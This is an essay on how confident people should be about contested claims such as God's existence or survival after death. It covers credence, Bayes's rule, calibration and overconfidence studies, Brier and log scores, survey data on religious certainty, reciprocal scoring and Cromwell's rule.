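# How confident to be about contested religious and metaphysical claims

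## Belief, degrees of confidence and the questions at issue

Religious and metaphysical claims concern what exists or happens beyond the reach of ordinary observation, such as the claim that there is a God or that a person goes on existing after the body dies. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief, covers how confident people should be about such claims. Probability theory provides a way to measure confidence, and psychologists have studied how well people's confidence matches the facts.

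Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), in *Religious and spiritual beliefs*, report from a Pew Research Center survey that 83% of US adults believe in God or a universal spirit and that 54% do so with absolute certainty. In the same survey, 86% said that humans have a soul or spirit as well as a body, and 67% believed in heaven. Since 2007, the share who believe in God has dropped by 9 percentage points, and the share who are certain has dropped by 17.

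### Three questions without an agreed test

The answer to whether God exists depends partly on what "God" means. Much of the philosophical literature is about an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator. Paul Draper points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) that there are many other conceptions of God, Western and non-Western, and that most atheists have considered only one or two. A claim about "God or a universal spirit" is much vaguer than any creed. Vaguer claims can be true in more ways, so a single degree of confidence does not fit all of these claims.

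Even people who agree on one conception of God disagree about how probable it was before any evidence came in, and about which way the evidence points. Robin Le Poidevin, whose argument Draper sets out, argues that there is no firm basis for settling either question. One difficulty is that atheism is only the claim that theism is false, so it covers many different accounts of the world, some of which fit the evidence far better than others. To judge how well atheism as a whole fits the evidence, someone would have to average over all of them, which nobody has tried to do. People also disagree about what counts as evidence. Alvin Plantinga and other "Reformed epistemologists" think that belief in God can be a starting point for reasoning, much as a memory is. An agnostic can reply that memory works in nearly everyone nearly all the time, unlike a sense of the divine.

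Whether a person can survive death depends first on what a person is. If the mind is not a physical thing, as dualists think, it might outlast the body. If a person is wholly physical, as materialists think, survival would take something like a rebuilding of the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the afterlife argues that how reasonable it is to believe in survival depends on how reasonable wider convictions like these are. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Postmortem Survival*, from the Society for Psychical Research, lists mediumship, cases that suggest reincarnation, and near-death experiences as the main sources of empirical evidence. But even researchers who accept the reports can explain many of them without survival, by supposing that living people get the information through extrasensory perception. Sceptics will prefer to explain them by fraud, error or coincidence. Accurate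 messages from mediums have not ended the argument because they are roughly what we would expect under each of these explanations.

A reported miracle looks more tractable because it has a date and a place, but how people judge it still depends partly on what they believe about God. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *What is an Agnostic?*, took a miracle to be an event contrary to natural law and thought there was no evidence of any. He accepted that some sick people recover at Lourdes, the Catholic shrine in France, but thought any doctor they trusted could probably have cured them (he gave no figures for this). He dismissed the story that Joshua made the sun stand still as legend. A person may therefore accept that an event happened and dispute its cause, or dispute that it happened at all. Either way, nobody can repeat the event, so the only evidence is testimony and records. A reader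 who already believes in a God who acts in the world will think these more likely to be right than a reader who does not.

### Belief and credence

We ordinarily say that a person believes a claim, disbelieves it, or withholds belief. Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, explains why many philosophers find these three options too coarse. She believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but she is far more confident of the sum. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Her credence is about 0.9 for the sunshine and about 0.9999 for the sum.

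On the "threshold view", believing something means having a high enough credence in it. Jackson and Mooney (2021), in *Probing the mind of God*, illustrate this with a cut-off of 0.75: someone whose credence that it will rain is 0.8 believes that it will, and someone at 0.7 does not. Lotteries are a problem for this view. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, so with the cut-off at 0.75 a person would believe of every ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Some philosophers conclude that a high credence is not enough for belief. Others keep the threshold and deny that a person who believes each of many claims must also believe that all of them are true.

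The same arithmetic applies to creeds. Suppose a believer gives each of a creed's twenty articles a credence of 0.95. If the articles were independent, her credence that all twenty are true should be about 0.36. Real articles of faith support one another, so the figure would be higher, but it would still be lower than her credence in any one article.

Actual people can also believe a claim while having low credence in it. 3:16's interview with Jackson, *Pascal's Wager*, describes a woman who has moved abroad for a demanding job and cannot shake the belief that her family and friends think ill of her. She knows her only evidence is that she has been out of touch, and her credence is low. Something similar may be true of a churchgoer with doubts or an atheist who is nervous in a graveyard.

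An old way to measure a person's credence is to look at the bets they would accept. On this view, someone who would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, recounts the standard counterexample, a Zen monk who is quite sure which mountain he is looking at but has no preferences and so will not bet on anything. She suggests asking people how confident they are, and allowing that the answer may be vague. Few people have a credence of exactly 0.37 in life after death. Giving a number is still useful, because it makes clear whether "I'm fairly sure" means 60% or 95%.

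### Odds and Bayes's rule

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 10% probability of being true has a 90% probability of being false, so its odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Odds convert back to a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the two, so odds of 1 to 3 give 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Even odds, 1 to 1, give 50%.

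Odds make it easy to see what a piece of evidence should do. The credence held before the evidence is taken into account is the prior. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule then says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Suppose a woman gives survival of death a prior of 10%, then finds evidence for it with a Bayes factor of 3. Her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 1:3, so her new credence is 25%.

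Counting cases shows why the rule works. In 100 situations like hers, the claim would be true in 10 and false in 90. If the evidence turns up in 60% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones, a factor of 3, it turns up in 6 true cases and 18 false ones. She knows that she is in one of these 24 cases, and the claim is true in 6 of them, or a quarter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the general procedure in the same way, as striking out every possibility that the evidence excludes and scaling up the rest without changing their proportions.

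The same evidence leaves people with different priors in different places.

| Prior | Odds before | Odds after a Bayes factor of 3 | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 33 | about 3% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | about 96% |

In some fields nobody disputes the inputs to a probability calculation, so anyone using the same figures gets the same answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses American death figures for 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million people died, so a randomly chosen person's odds of dying that year were roughly 1 to 114. People aged 75 or over made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who lived. Learning that the person was 75 or over multiplies the odds by about 10, which raises the probability of death from under 1% to about 8%.

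Nobody has a count of universes with and without a creator from which to read off a prior for God's existence, or to work out how often a world with a creator would contain this much suffering or order. Bayesians also disagree about which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also want the prior to be free of bias, which for many of them means spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to, a rule that critics have long disputed. A theist and an atheist can therefore use Bayes's rule to locate their disagreement, but not to settle who is right. If they differ only in their priors, enough shared evidence should bring them closer, but it may not if they differ over the Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the evidence favors one view over the other.

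### Theism, atheism and agnosticism

Theism is the claim that God exists. "Atheism" and "agnosticism" are harder to define, because people use them for different kinds of thing. Draper, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a claim about God, a state of mind, and a claim about what anyone knows or can know.

Most philosophers use "atheism" to mean the claim that God does not exist, and an atheist is someone who believes that claim. Many other people use the word for a state of mind, the mere absence of belief in God. Draper thinks this second usage is a poor one for philosophy because arguments can support or undermine a claim but not a state of mind. It would also count people as atheists if they think God's existence is more probable than not but stop short of believing in God.

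The biologist T. H. Huxley coined "agnostic" in the nineteenth century for people who, like himself, confessed ignorance where others were dogmatic. The word can describe someone who has considered whether God exists and neither believes nor disbelieves it, a state of mind philosophers call suspension of judgment. Agnosticism can also mean the claim that nobody knows whether God exists. A person can accept that claim without suspending judgment. For example, she may believe that there is no God and admit that neither she nor anyone else knows it. Some believers, called fideists, have faith even though they think reason leaves the matter wholly open. The philosopher Anthony Kenny called himself an agnostic because he could find flaws in every argument on both sides. That may be a good reason for Kenny to suspend judgment, but it takes a further argument to show that nobody else is justified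 in holding an opinion.

None of these labels implies a specific degree of confidence. An atheist believes that there is no God, but belief does not require certainty. In the Pew survey, Smith and colleagues found that about half of American atheists were absolutely certain. In another American survey, Daniel Cox (2019) found that more than a quarter of atheists were not completely certain. The two figures do not match closely, but in both surveys a good many atheists had some doubt.

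Bullivant, Farias and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Unbelief*, asked people in six countries how strongly they agreed that their beliefs about God's existence were the right ones. Among American atheists, 45% agreed strongly, compared with 44% of Americans in general. Atheists in Brazil and China were less confident than the general population in their countries. This is decent evidence against the stereotype that atheists are uniquely dogmatic, though it doesn't show whether any group's confidence is justified.

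Agnostics need not think God's existence 50% likely. Russell wrote that an agnostic may think God no more probable than Zeus or Poseidon, whose non-existence he could not prove either. Elsewhere he said that he would call himself an agnostic about both the Olympian gods and the Christian God when speaking to philosophers, but an atheist about both in popular speech. His credence was presumably the same in either case. Other agnostics lean towards belief. In the Pew survey, 43% of agnostics said they believed in God or a universal spirit.

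It also does not follow from Le Poidevin's two premises that 50% is the right degree of confidence in theism. Draper describes how both premises could hold while theism was very improbable. To use invented figures, suppose that before the evidence is considered, theism is at most ten times as probable as reductive physicalism, a specific form of atheism on which everything is at bottom physical. Suppose also that the evidence is a thousand times more probable if physicalism is true than if theism is. Physicalism then ends up at least a hundred times as probable as theism, which puts theism below 1%, even though nobody has worked out how well atheism as a whole explains anything. Draper suspects that no parallel argument could show theism to be probable, probably because showing that theism is more probable than one form of atheism would leave all the other forms to be ruled out. The argument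 is weakest in its assumption that the evidence strongly favours physicalism. Many theists would say that the evidence favours theism, and if they are right the argument fails.

### Too much confidence and too little

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid cites research in which experienced forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but nobody who gives the existence of God a 30% chance gets such an answer. Calibration is therefore much harder to measure for religious and metaphysical claims, though it is no less valuable.

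A person can be more or less confident than the evidence supports. The woman who began at 10% and then saw evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 has reason to be at 25%. She is overconfident if she announces that science has proved life after death. She is underconfident if she stays at 10% because the evidence "doesn't prove anything", since evidence can make a claim more probable without proving it.

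Confident denial needs grounds as good as confident belief does. Someone with a credence of 0.02 that God exists is 98% confident that there is no God, and needs grounds as good as those of a theist who is 98% confident that there is one. Having no firm opinion can also be unjustified. Suppose that a statue appears to weep and a plumber finds a leaking pipe directly behind its eyes. A visitor who has seen the pipe and still puts the chance of a miracle at 50% is estimating it far too high, even though 50% may sound modest.

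## Calibration when the answer is never revealed

Researchers measure calibration by collecting many judgments that they can check against known answers. They sort the judgments by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. A single judgment shows almost nothing about calibration. In the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous puts the number of judgments needed for a reliable result in the hundreds.

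A person's average confidence can match their average accuracy even when they are poorly calibrated. Plous imagines someone who is 60% confident about half of the questions and 100% confident about the rest, and who is right 80% of the time in each half. This person's confidence and accuracy both average 80%, but they are underconfident when fairly unsure and overconfident when certain. A calibration curve shows both errors because it plots accuracy separately for each level of confidence. Such curves show that physicians diagnosing pneumonia, unlike weather forecasters, are right much less often than their confidence implies.

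Good calibration is also possible without any knowledge. Someone who gives 50% to every claim and 50% to its denial will be right exactly half the time. An agnostic who treated all religious claims this way would be perfectly calibrated, but would tell us nothing about which claims are true. Researchers use scoring rules to reward knowledge as well as calibration.

### Two ways to score confidence

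The Brier score, which takes its name from the statistician Glenn Brier, is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the person gave to whatever turned out to be the case. If q is the stated probability that a claim is true, the penalties are:

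Brier: (1 − q)² if the claim is true, q² if it is false

Logarithmic: −ln q if the claim is true, −ln(1 − q) if it is false

Lower is better on both. Suppose a man makes many claims, 95% of which are true. The table compares four ways he might state his confidence in them.

| He says | Brier penalty when wrong | Average Brier penalty | Log penalty when wrong | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
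| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.0475 | 3.00 | 0.199 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.0499 | 6.91 | 0.346 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.05 | infinite | infinite |

On either rule, a person expects to do best by stating the credence they actually have. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Someone whose credence is p and who says q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

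The last term is the same whatever the person says, so the total is smallest when q equals p. The first term is the penalty for misstating one's confidence. For the man who says 99.9% when 95% would be right, it is 0.049², or about 0.0024, so his Brier score hardly worsens.

His log score is poor because the log penalty has no upper limit. Each time he cuts his stated chance of error by a factor of ten, the penalty for an error rises by about 2.3. If he claims 100% certainty and is wrong even once, the penalty is infinite, and no run of later successes can make his average finite again. This is one argument for Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to give probability 0 or 1 only to statements that logic proves true or false.

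The choice between the rules matters for religion because so many people are certain, or nearly certain, of their views about it. Under the Brier score, a theist or an atheist who rounds 95% up to certainty scores only slightly worse. The log score is the better guide if anything important depends on the difference between a small chance of being wrong and none.

### How often certain people are right

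In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran a series of experiments on extreme confidence, which Plous describes. Volunteers answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability, from 0.5 to 1, that each answer was right. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70 to 85% of the time.

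The volunteers might have been bad at expressing confidence as probabilities, so the researchers asked for odds instead. They listed more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and asked volunteers which was more frequent in the United States and what odds they would give that they were right. Confidence matched accuracy fairly well up to odds of about 3 to 1. Beyond that, accuracy barely rose as confidence increased. At 100 to 1, people were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90% of the time, which would justify odds of between 6 and 9 to 1.

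These answers do badly on the log score. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 and is right 73% of the time has an average penalty of about 1.25, nearly twice the penalty for always saying 50%. Even at 90% accuracy, giving odds of 10,000 to 1 scores worse than always saying 50%.

After a twenty-minute lecture on how odds work, volunteers were still overconfident, giving odds of 1,000 to 1 where 5 to 1 would have been right. People apparently meant the odds they gave. When the researchers asked 42 people whether they would bet money on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, 39 said yes, and the bets would have lost them more than $140 in total. In a final version, the researchers played out the bets. Thirteen of 19 people agreed to take part, and they were wrong on 12% of the questions, though odds of 50 to 1 imply about 2%. Each would have lost between $1 and $11 if the researchers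 had not waived the debts.

The main criticism of this work is about how the questions were chosen. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argue that people answer such questions from cues. Asked which of two German cities is larger, a person may remember that only one has a team in the top football league. That cue gave the right answer for 91% of the pairs of large West German cities to which it applied, so a person who relies on it and feels 91% confident is well calibrated over all those pairs. But quiz writers tend to choose questions where the usual cues fail. They ask whether New York or Rome is farther north (it is Rome, and almost everyone gets it wrong), not whether Berlin or Rome is. Someone with sensible confidence will look overconfident on a quiz made up of such questions.

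To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the other, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 possible pairs.

| | General-knowledge questions | Randomly drawn cities |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
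| Answers that were right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Right when "100%" sure | 72.4% | 90.8% |

On average, overconfidence vanished when the questions were chosen at random. In a second experiment with 97 new students, it was about 2 to 4 points on the random set and 14 to 16 on the selected set. Overconfidence returned when the researchers selected 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, so the subject matter did not explain the difference. This comparison does not quite separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, since selecting hard questions changes both. Other researchers had already found that overconfidence grows as questions get harder, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Plous reports that overconfidence is greatest when people do little better than chance, and that people who get more than 80% right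 are often underconfident.

The criticism explains the average gap between confidence and accuracy better than it explains errors made with certainty. Even when the cities were drawn at random, students were wrong on about one in eleven of the answers they marked as 100% certain. People are also overconfident outside trick questions. Plous cites work by Lee Ross and colleagues (1990) on more than 10,000 everyday predictions, in which people forecast their own and others' behaviour and were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 points.

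Religious questions are probably more like the quiz than like the random sample. People argue about them because familiar cues, such as the order and suffering in nature, seem to support different answers. If these questions do resemble the quiz, its worse calibration figures are the more relevant ones for believers and non-believers alike.

### How many people are certain about God

In its 2023–24 survey, Pew asked everyone, including non-believers, how certain they were about God. In Burge's (2026) analysis of the data, *Belief Isn't Dying, It's Just Getting Less Certain*, 55% were certain that God exists and another 22% were fairly certain. Just under 6% were certain that God does not exist, and another 7% were fairly certain. About two-thirds of believers were certain, compared with fewer than half of non-believers.

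Younger Americans are less certain that God exists. Almost two-thirds of those born before 1970 were certain, against 42% of those born in the 1990s and 39% of those born in the 2000s. Younger people are more likely than older people to say they are fairly certain that God exists, and only 6% of the youngest group are certain that God does not exist. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* reports that the share of Christians who were absolutely certain also fell, from 80% in 2007 to 73% in 2023–24.

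The General Social Survey, another long-running American study, shows the same trend with a different question. Earls reports that 65% of Americans said in 1993 that they knew God existed and had no doubts, and that the share has since fallen to 50%. The Hill's *Does God exist?* puts the 2022 figure at just under 50%, down from over 60% in 2008. The trend shows little sign of reversing as people get older. Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, finds no clear evidence that any generation the Pew surveys can track has recently become more religious.

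Few of the people who chose "absolutely certain" on a survey can have meant a credence of exactly 1. Some will have meant that they never seriously wonder about the question, and others that they are loyal to their faith. Cox found that finer-grained questions reveal more doubt than earlier surveys suggested, among both believers and non-believers.

Suppose, though, that they did mean 100%. People who are certain that God exists and people who are certain that God does not exist cannot both be right, so one group gets an infinite log penalty. Among Americans who are certain one way or the other, about 90% are right if God exists and about 10% are right if not. As a group they are therefore too confident, and we can tell this without knowing whether God exists. It does not follow that any particular person is too confident, because that person may have better evidence than the others. The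 90% figure also depends heavily on how common belief in God is in the United States. In a country where the people who are certain were evenly split, half of them would be wrong whether or not God exists.

### Dogmatism in believers and non-believers

Certainty is dogmatic when someone treats a claim as closed to all further evidence although the evidence has not settled it. Being certain that Paris is in France is not dogmatic, because the evidence has settled that. Psychologists who study dogmatism often measure something different. For example, *What Makes You So Sure?* (Friedman and Jack, 2017) uses "dogmatism" to mean certainty in one's beliefs, whether or not that certainty is justified.

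Some measures of dogmatism make atheists undogmatic by definition. *The Negative Relationship between Reasoning and Religiosity* uses a five-point scale of belief, from "absolute certainty" to "atheist", as a proxy for religious dogmatism. The most dogmatic group on this scale scored 0.27 standard deviations lower than the least dogmatic on a set of reasoning and memory tests. But an atheist who would not change their mind for anything would still be classed as undogmatic. The result may be evidence about how religious belief relates to test scores, but it can't show whether believers are more dogmatic than atheists.

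In *Are atheists undogmatic?*, Uzarevic, Saroglou and Clobert (2017) measured three kinds of rigidity separately in 788 people in the United Kingdom, France and Spain. The Independent's *Atheists are less open-minded than religious people, study claims* reports that the sample included 445 atheists and agnostics and 255 Christians. The study measured how dogmatic people said they were, how unwilling they were to endorse statements that contradicted each other, and their "myside bias", here a reluctance to take up a point of view different from their own.

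Non-believers scored lower than Christians on self-reported dogmatism and higher on the other two measures. Agnostics were much like atheists overall. Uzarevic told PsyPost that the effects were "quite small" and that the study needed replication, partly because the online sample may not have been representative. With effects of that size, you can infer very little about how rigid someone is from whether they are a Christian or an atheist. The second measure is also ambiguous, since people who refuse to endorse two contradictory statements may be rigid or may equally have noticed the contradiction.

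Measuring what people do when they could learn more would come closer to capturing dogmatic certainty as defined here. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* reports such a study, though not one about religion. In it, 370 American adults did a task in which they could look for further information, then filled in questionnaires about how rigid their beliefs were. The more dogmatic people searched less, and a second sample of 364 showed the same pattern. A similar test could offer theists, atheists and agnostics the chance to read the best case against their own view.

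### What is missing in religion

All the calibration experiments relied on an answer key, which nobody has for the existence of God. If people survive death, the dead cannot report it in a way that everyone accepts, and if death is the end, nobody will ever find out that it is. Some details of reported miracles can be checked, since a laboratory may be able to date a relic or a doctor to check a diagnosis, but such tests usually leave the cause open.

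A theist who gives God's existence a 99% probability and an atheist who gives it 1% therefore both lack a track record on the question. This doesn't make their confidence wrong, but neither can defend it by pointing to past success on the same kind of question. There are several ways to look for a substitute.

### Treating one's certainties as a group

People can ask how often they have been right when they felt as sure as they do now, and there is some evidence that this helps. After the students in Konstanz had finished, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked them what share of their answers at each level of confidence had been right. For the answers they had marked as 100% certain, the students guessed 93%, and the true figure was 88.8%. So they expected some of these answers to be wrong, even though they had marked each one as 100% certain. On the 50 general-knowledge questions, they also estimated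 how many they had got right to within about one, although they had been overconfident on individual questions.

To check her confidence against her track record, a person must decide which past judgments to count, and nothing in probability theory determines the correct group. A woman who is certain that God exists is also certain that she had toast for breakfast. If breakfasts count, she has been right thousands of times and her record is superb. If she counts only disputed matters about which she was once certain and later learned the answer, such as an election result or a friend's guilt, she may find she was right 80% of the time. These cases are more like the question of God, but there are few of them, and she may have forgotten some of her worst mistakes. An atheist who is certain there is no God has the same problem.

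The exercise is still useful. If she was right about 80% of the time when she felt certain about disputed questions, she needs a reason to think her certainty about God is better founded. A stronger feeling of certainty is a poor reason, because accuracy rose little in the odds experiment as confidence went from 100:1 to 1,000,000:1.

Logic alone is sometimes enough to score a group of people's beliefs. Suppose ten believers are each 99% sure of a different creed, and each creed contradicts the other nine. At most one creed is true, so at least nine of the believers are wrong. An atheist who rejects all ten creeds is right about at least nine of them, but a follower of one creed who rejects the other nine is right about at least eight. Both scores are high because the creeds are incompatible, so the atheist's score does not show whether all ten are false.

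### Carrying over a record from other questions

A person could also build up a record on questions whose answers can be checked, and use it to support their confidence in religious and metaphysical claims. If someone's 90% judgments about elections, medicine and history turn out to be right 90% of the time, perhaps we should take their 90% judgments about miracles seriously too.

How far this works depends on what made the record good. Plous notes that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, all of whom get regular feedback on their judgments, show little or no overconfidence. Theologians and professional sceptics hear plenty of arguments from each other but get no such feedback. They may be more like the participants in an experiment by Stuart Oskamp (1965), also described by Plous. Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case study of a troubled man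 in four parts and asked the same questions about him after each part. After the first part they were right 26% of the time and 33% confident. As they read on, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not rise significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. A lifetime of reading about God may also make people more confident without making them more accurate, unless something in the reading shows them where they are wrong.

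Loyalties can also make confidence a poor guide to accuracy. In 1984 Plous and Philip Zimbardo published a survey that asked 3,500 magazine readers to tell American from Soviet actions and statements in ten descriptions with the countries' names removed. The readers got 4.9 out of 10 right on average, about the same as chance. The most confident got 5.1, and differed from the rest mainly in other ways, such as that twice as many of them wanted to increase defence spending. This suggests that a good record on trivia or the weather is weak evidence about someone's calibration on religion, and that a record on politically charged questions would be more informative.

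Skill at quiz questions does nothing to support very small probabilities. Some people put the chance that Zeus exists at one in a billion billion, and some theists and atheists speak of each other's views in similar terms. If a person has made n judgments of a given kind without a mistake, their true error rate could still be about 3/n, since at that rate a spotless run would happen 5% of the time. A spotless run of 3,000 judgments therefore supports a confidence of about 99.9%. To support one in a billion billion in the same way, a person would need to make three billion billion judgments without an error, which would take about 95 billion years at one a second.

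The objection is correct about numbers like one in a billion billion, which can come only from a calculation whose parts are well understood. We can calculate, without trying it, that a fair coin has about that chance of landing heads sixty times in a row. Nobody has a comparable calculation for Zeus, so in his case the number just means "extremely improbable". But the objection does not apply to more modest figures. Someone who is right only 85% of the time when 99% confident on disputed questions has good reason to lower a 99% about God, and even better reason to distrust a feeling that the chance of error is one in a billion billion.

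### Predicting other careful judges

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score answers to questions that never resolve. The method divides forecasters with good track records into two separate teams and pays each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer themselves. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the method for questions on which accuracy is hard to check, such as the risk of human extinction.

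Karger and colleagues tested whether forecasters lose accuracy when they try to match each other's forecasts, starting with questions whose answers would become known. In early June 2021 they asked people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and kept 1,284 in the final sample. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in an earlier tournament. The third group's prizes were awarded by lottery, regardless of accuracy.

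The researchers measured each person's error on a standardised scale, where lower is better. The median was −0.53 in the Brier group, −0.52 in the group that tried to match the panel and −0.34 in the lottery group. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the third. On a second measure, which covered both people's central estimates and how they spread their probabilities, the Brier group did somewhat better than the matching group (−0.61 against −0.51). The superforecasters did best on the main measure, at −0.87. So trying to predict good judges worked about as well as trying to predict the facts, at least when the judges were good.

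The second study was about questions whose answers could never be known. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. Nobody can observe what a policy would have done if the government did not adopt it. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 means identical orders.

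The forecasts that assumed no new policy could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and there were just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters had agreed about which policies would help most, but they also shared a serious underestimate of how bad the pandemic would be. Some of their rankings fit later research, such as the low value they put on banning gatherings of more than 50 people. Others fit less well. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

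Forecasters can agree under this method and still be wrong. Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster receives an independent clue that is correct on average, so the errors cancel out and the average forecast is close to the truth. If every clue is instead off by the same amount, the average forecast is off by that amount too. A forecaster who wants to match the others should then include the error, and someone who had discovered the truth would lose money by reporting it.

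People judging religious claims could easily share errors of this kind. A panel drawn from one seminary might agree that God's existence is 95% probable, while a panel drawn from a society of sceptics might agree on 3%. Members of each panel could predict one another's answers almost perfectly, yet at least one panel would be far from the truth. Mixing the two would not fix this, because the median would depend on how many people the organiser had invited from each side.

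Karger and colleagues also make assumptions that are hard to meet on religious questions. Under their method, if everyone submits the same careless guess, everyone wins. To rule this out, they assume that at least one forecaster is known to work hard, and that all the forecasters expect careful people to converge on the same answer. But careful people have studied the arguments about God for centuries without converging. The method also relies on choosing judges with good records, and nobody has a record on religious questions. The organisers would have to use records from other subjects, with all the weaknesses of doing so.

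Scoring forecasters on how well they match another team discourages them from using private evidence. A forecaster who has read an important article in a rare language should ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they know, so that useful information rarely stays private. But a person who believes that God once spoke to her can only describe the experience to her team, who cannot examine it themselves. The scoring would push her to set it aside whether or not it was good evidence. Even in the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

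The method could still usefully measure how well people understand the opposing view. A theist who can predict what careful atheists will say about the problem of evil, and how confident they will be, has shown that she understands the case against her, and the same is true of an atheist who can predict what theists will say. One could test such predictions now against surveys of philosophers, whose results are known. A high score would be evidence that a person's confidence does not rest on ignorance of the other side, though it would not show which side is right.

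## Certainty, and why arguments rarely deliver it

Two careful people can understand each other's case about God perfectly and still be certain of opposite answers. If their credences are exactly 0 and 1, neither can learn anything more about the question from evidence, whoever is right.

### Why evidence cannot move a credence of 0 or 1

Write P(H) for a person's credence in a claim H, and P(H | E) for her credence in H given some evidence E. When she learns E, Bayesians expect her to adopt P(H | E) as her new credence in H, a step they call conditioning. As long as P(E) is above zero,

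P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Suppose she starts with P(H) = 0. H and E can both be true only if H is true, so P(H and E) is also 0. Zero divided by a positive number is zero, so her new credence is still 0. If she starts with P(H) = 1, her credence that H is false is 0 and stays there, so her credence in H stays at 1.

A tiny positive credence is very different from zero. Suppose Anna gives a claim one chance in a million and Ben gives it none. They then see three independent pieces of evidence, each a thousand times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. This evidence multiplies Anna's odds by a billion, from about 1:1,000,000 to about 1,000:1, which raises her credence to 99.9%. Ben's odds stay at 0, because a billion times 0 is still 0.

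Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for what logic settles. This advice is called Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in 1650 and begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended, for example, leaving a small probability, even one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives the idea a probability of 0 would not change their mind even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

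Few people who call themselves absolutely certain mean that their credence is exactly 1, so few of them break the rule. An atheist who would reconsider if the stars rearranged themselves into a verse of scripture has a credence a little below 1, as does a believer who can name a discovery that would make him doubt.

### The case for regularity

Regularity is the principle that every claim that is possible should get a credence above zero. Its defenders regard it as a requirement of rationality and not just as sensible advice. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, sets out the main arguments for it premise by premise. The one closest to Lindley's example is about stubbornness:

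1. If a person's credence in H is 0, her credence in "H and E" is 0, whatever E is.
2. When a rational person learns E, her credence in H becomes P(H | E).
3. P(H | E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E), so it is 0 or, if P(E) is also 0, undefined.
4. So a person who starts at 0 will never become confident of H, whatever she learns.
5. But for any possible claim there is some evidence that would make a reasonable person confident of it.
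6. So a reasonable person does not give credence 0 to a possible claim.

Pruss (2021) similarly argues that evidence should be able to confirm a scientific theory such as relativity, and that no evidence can confirm a theory whose starting probability is zero.

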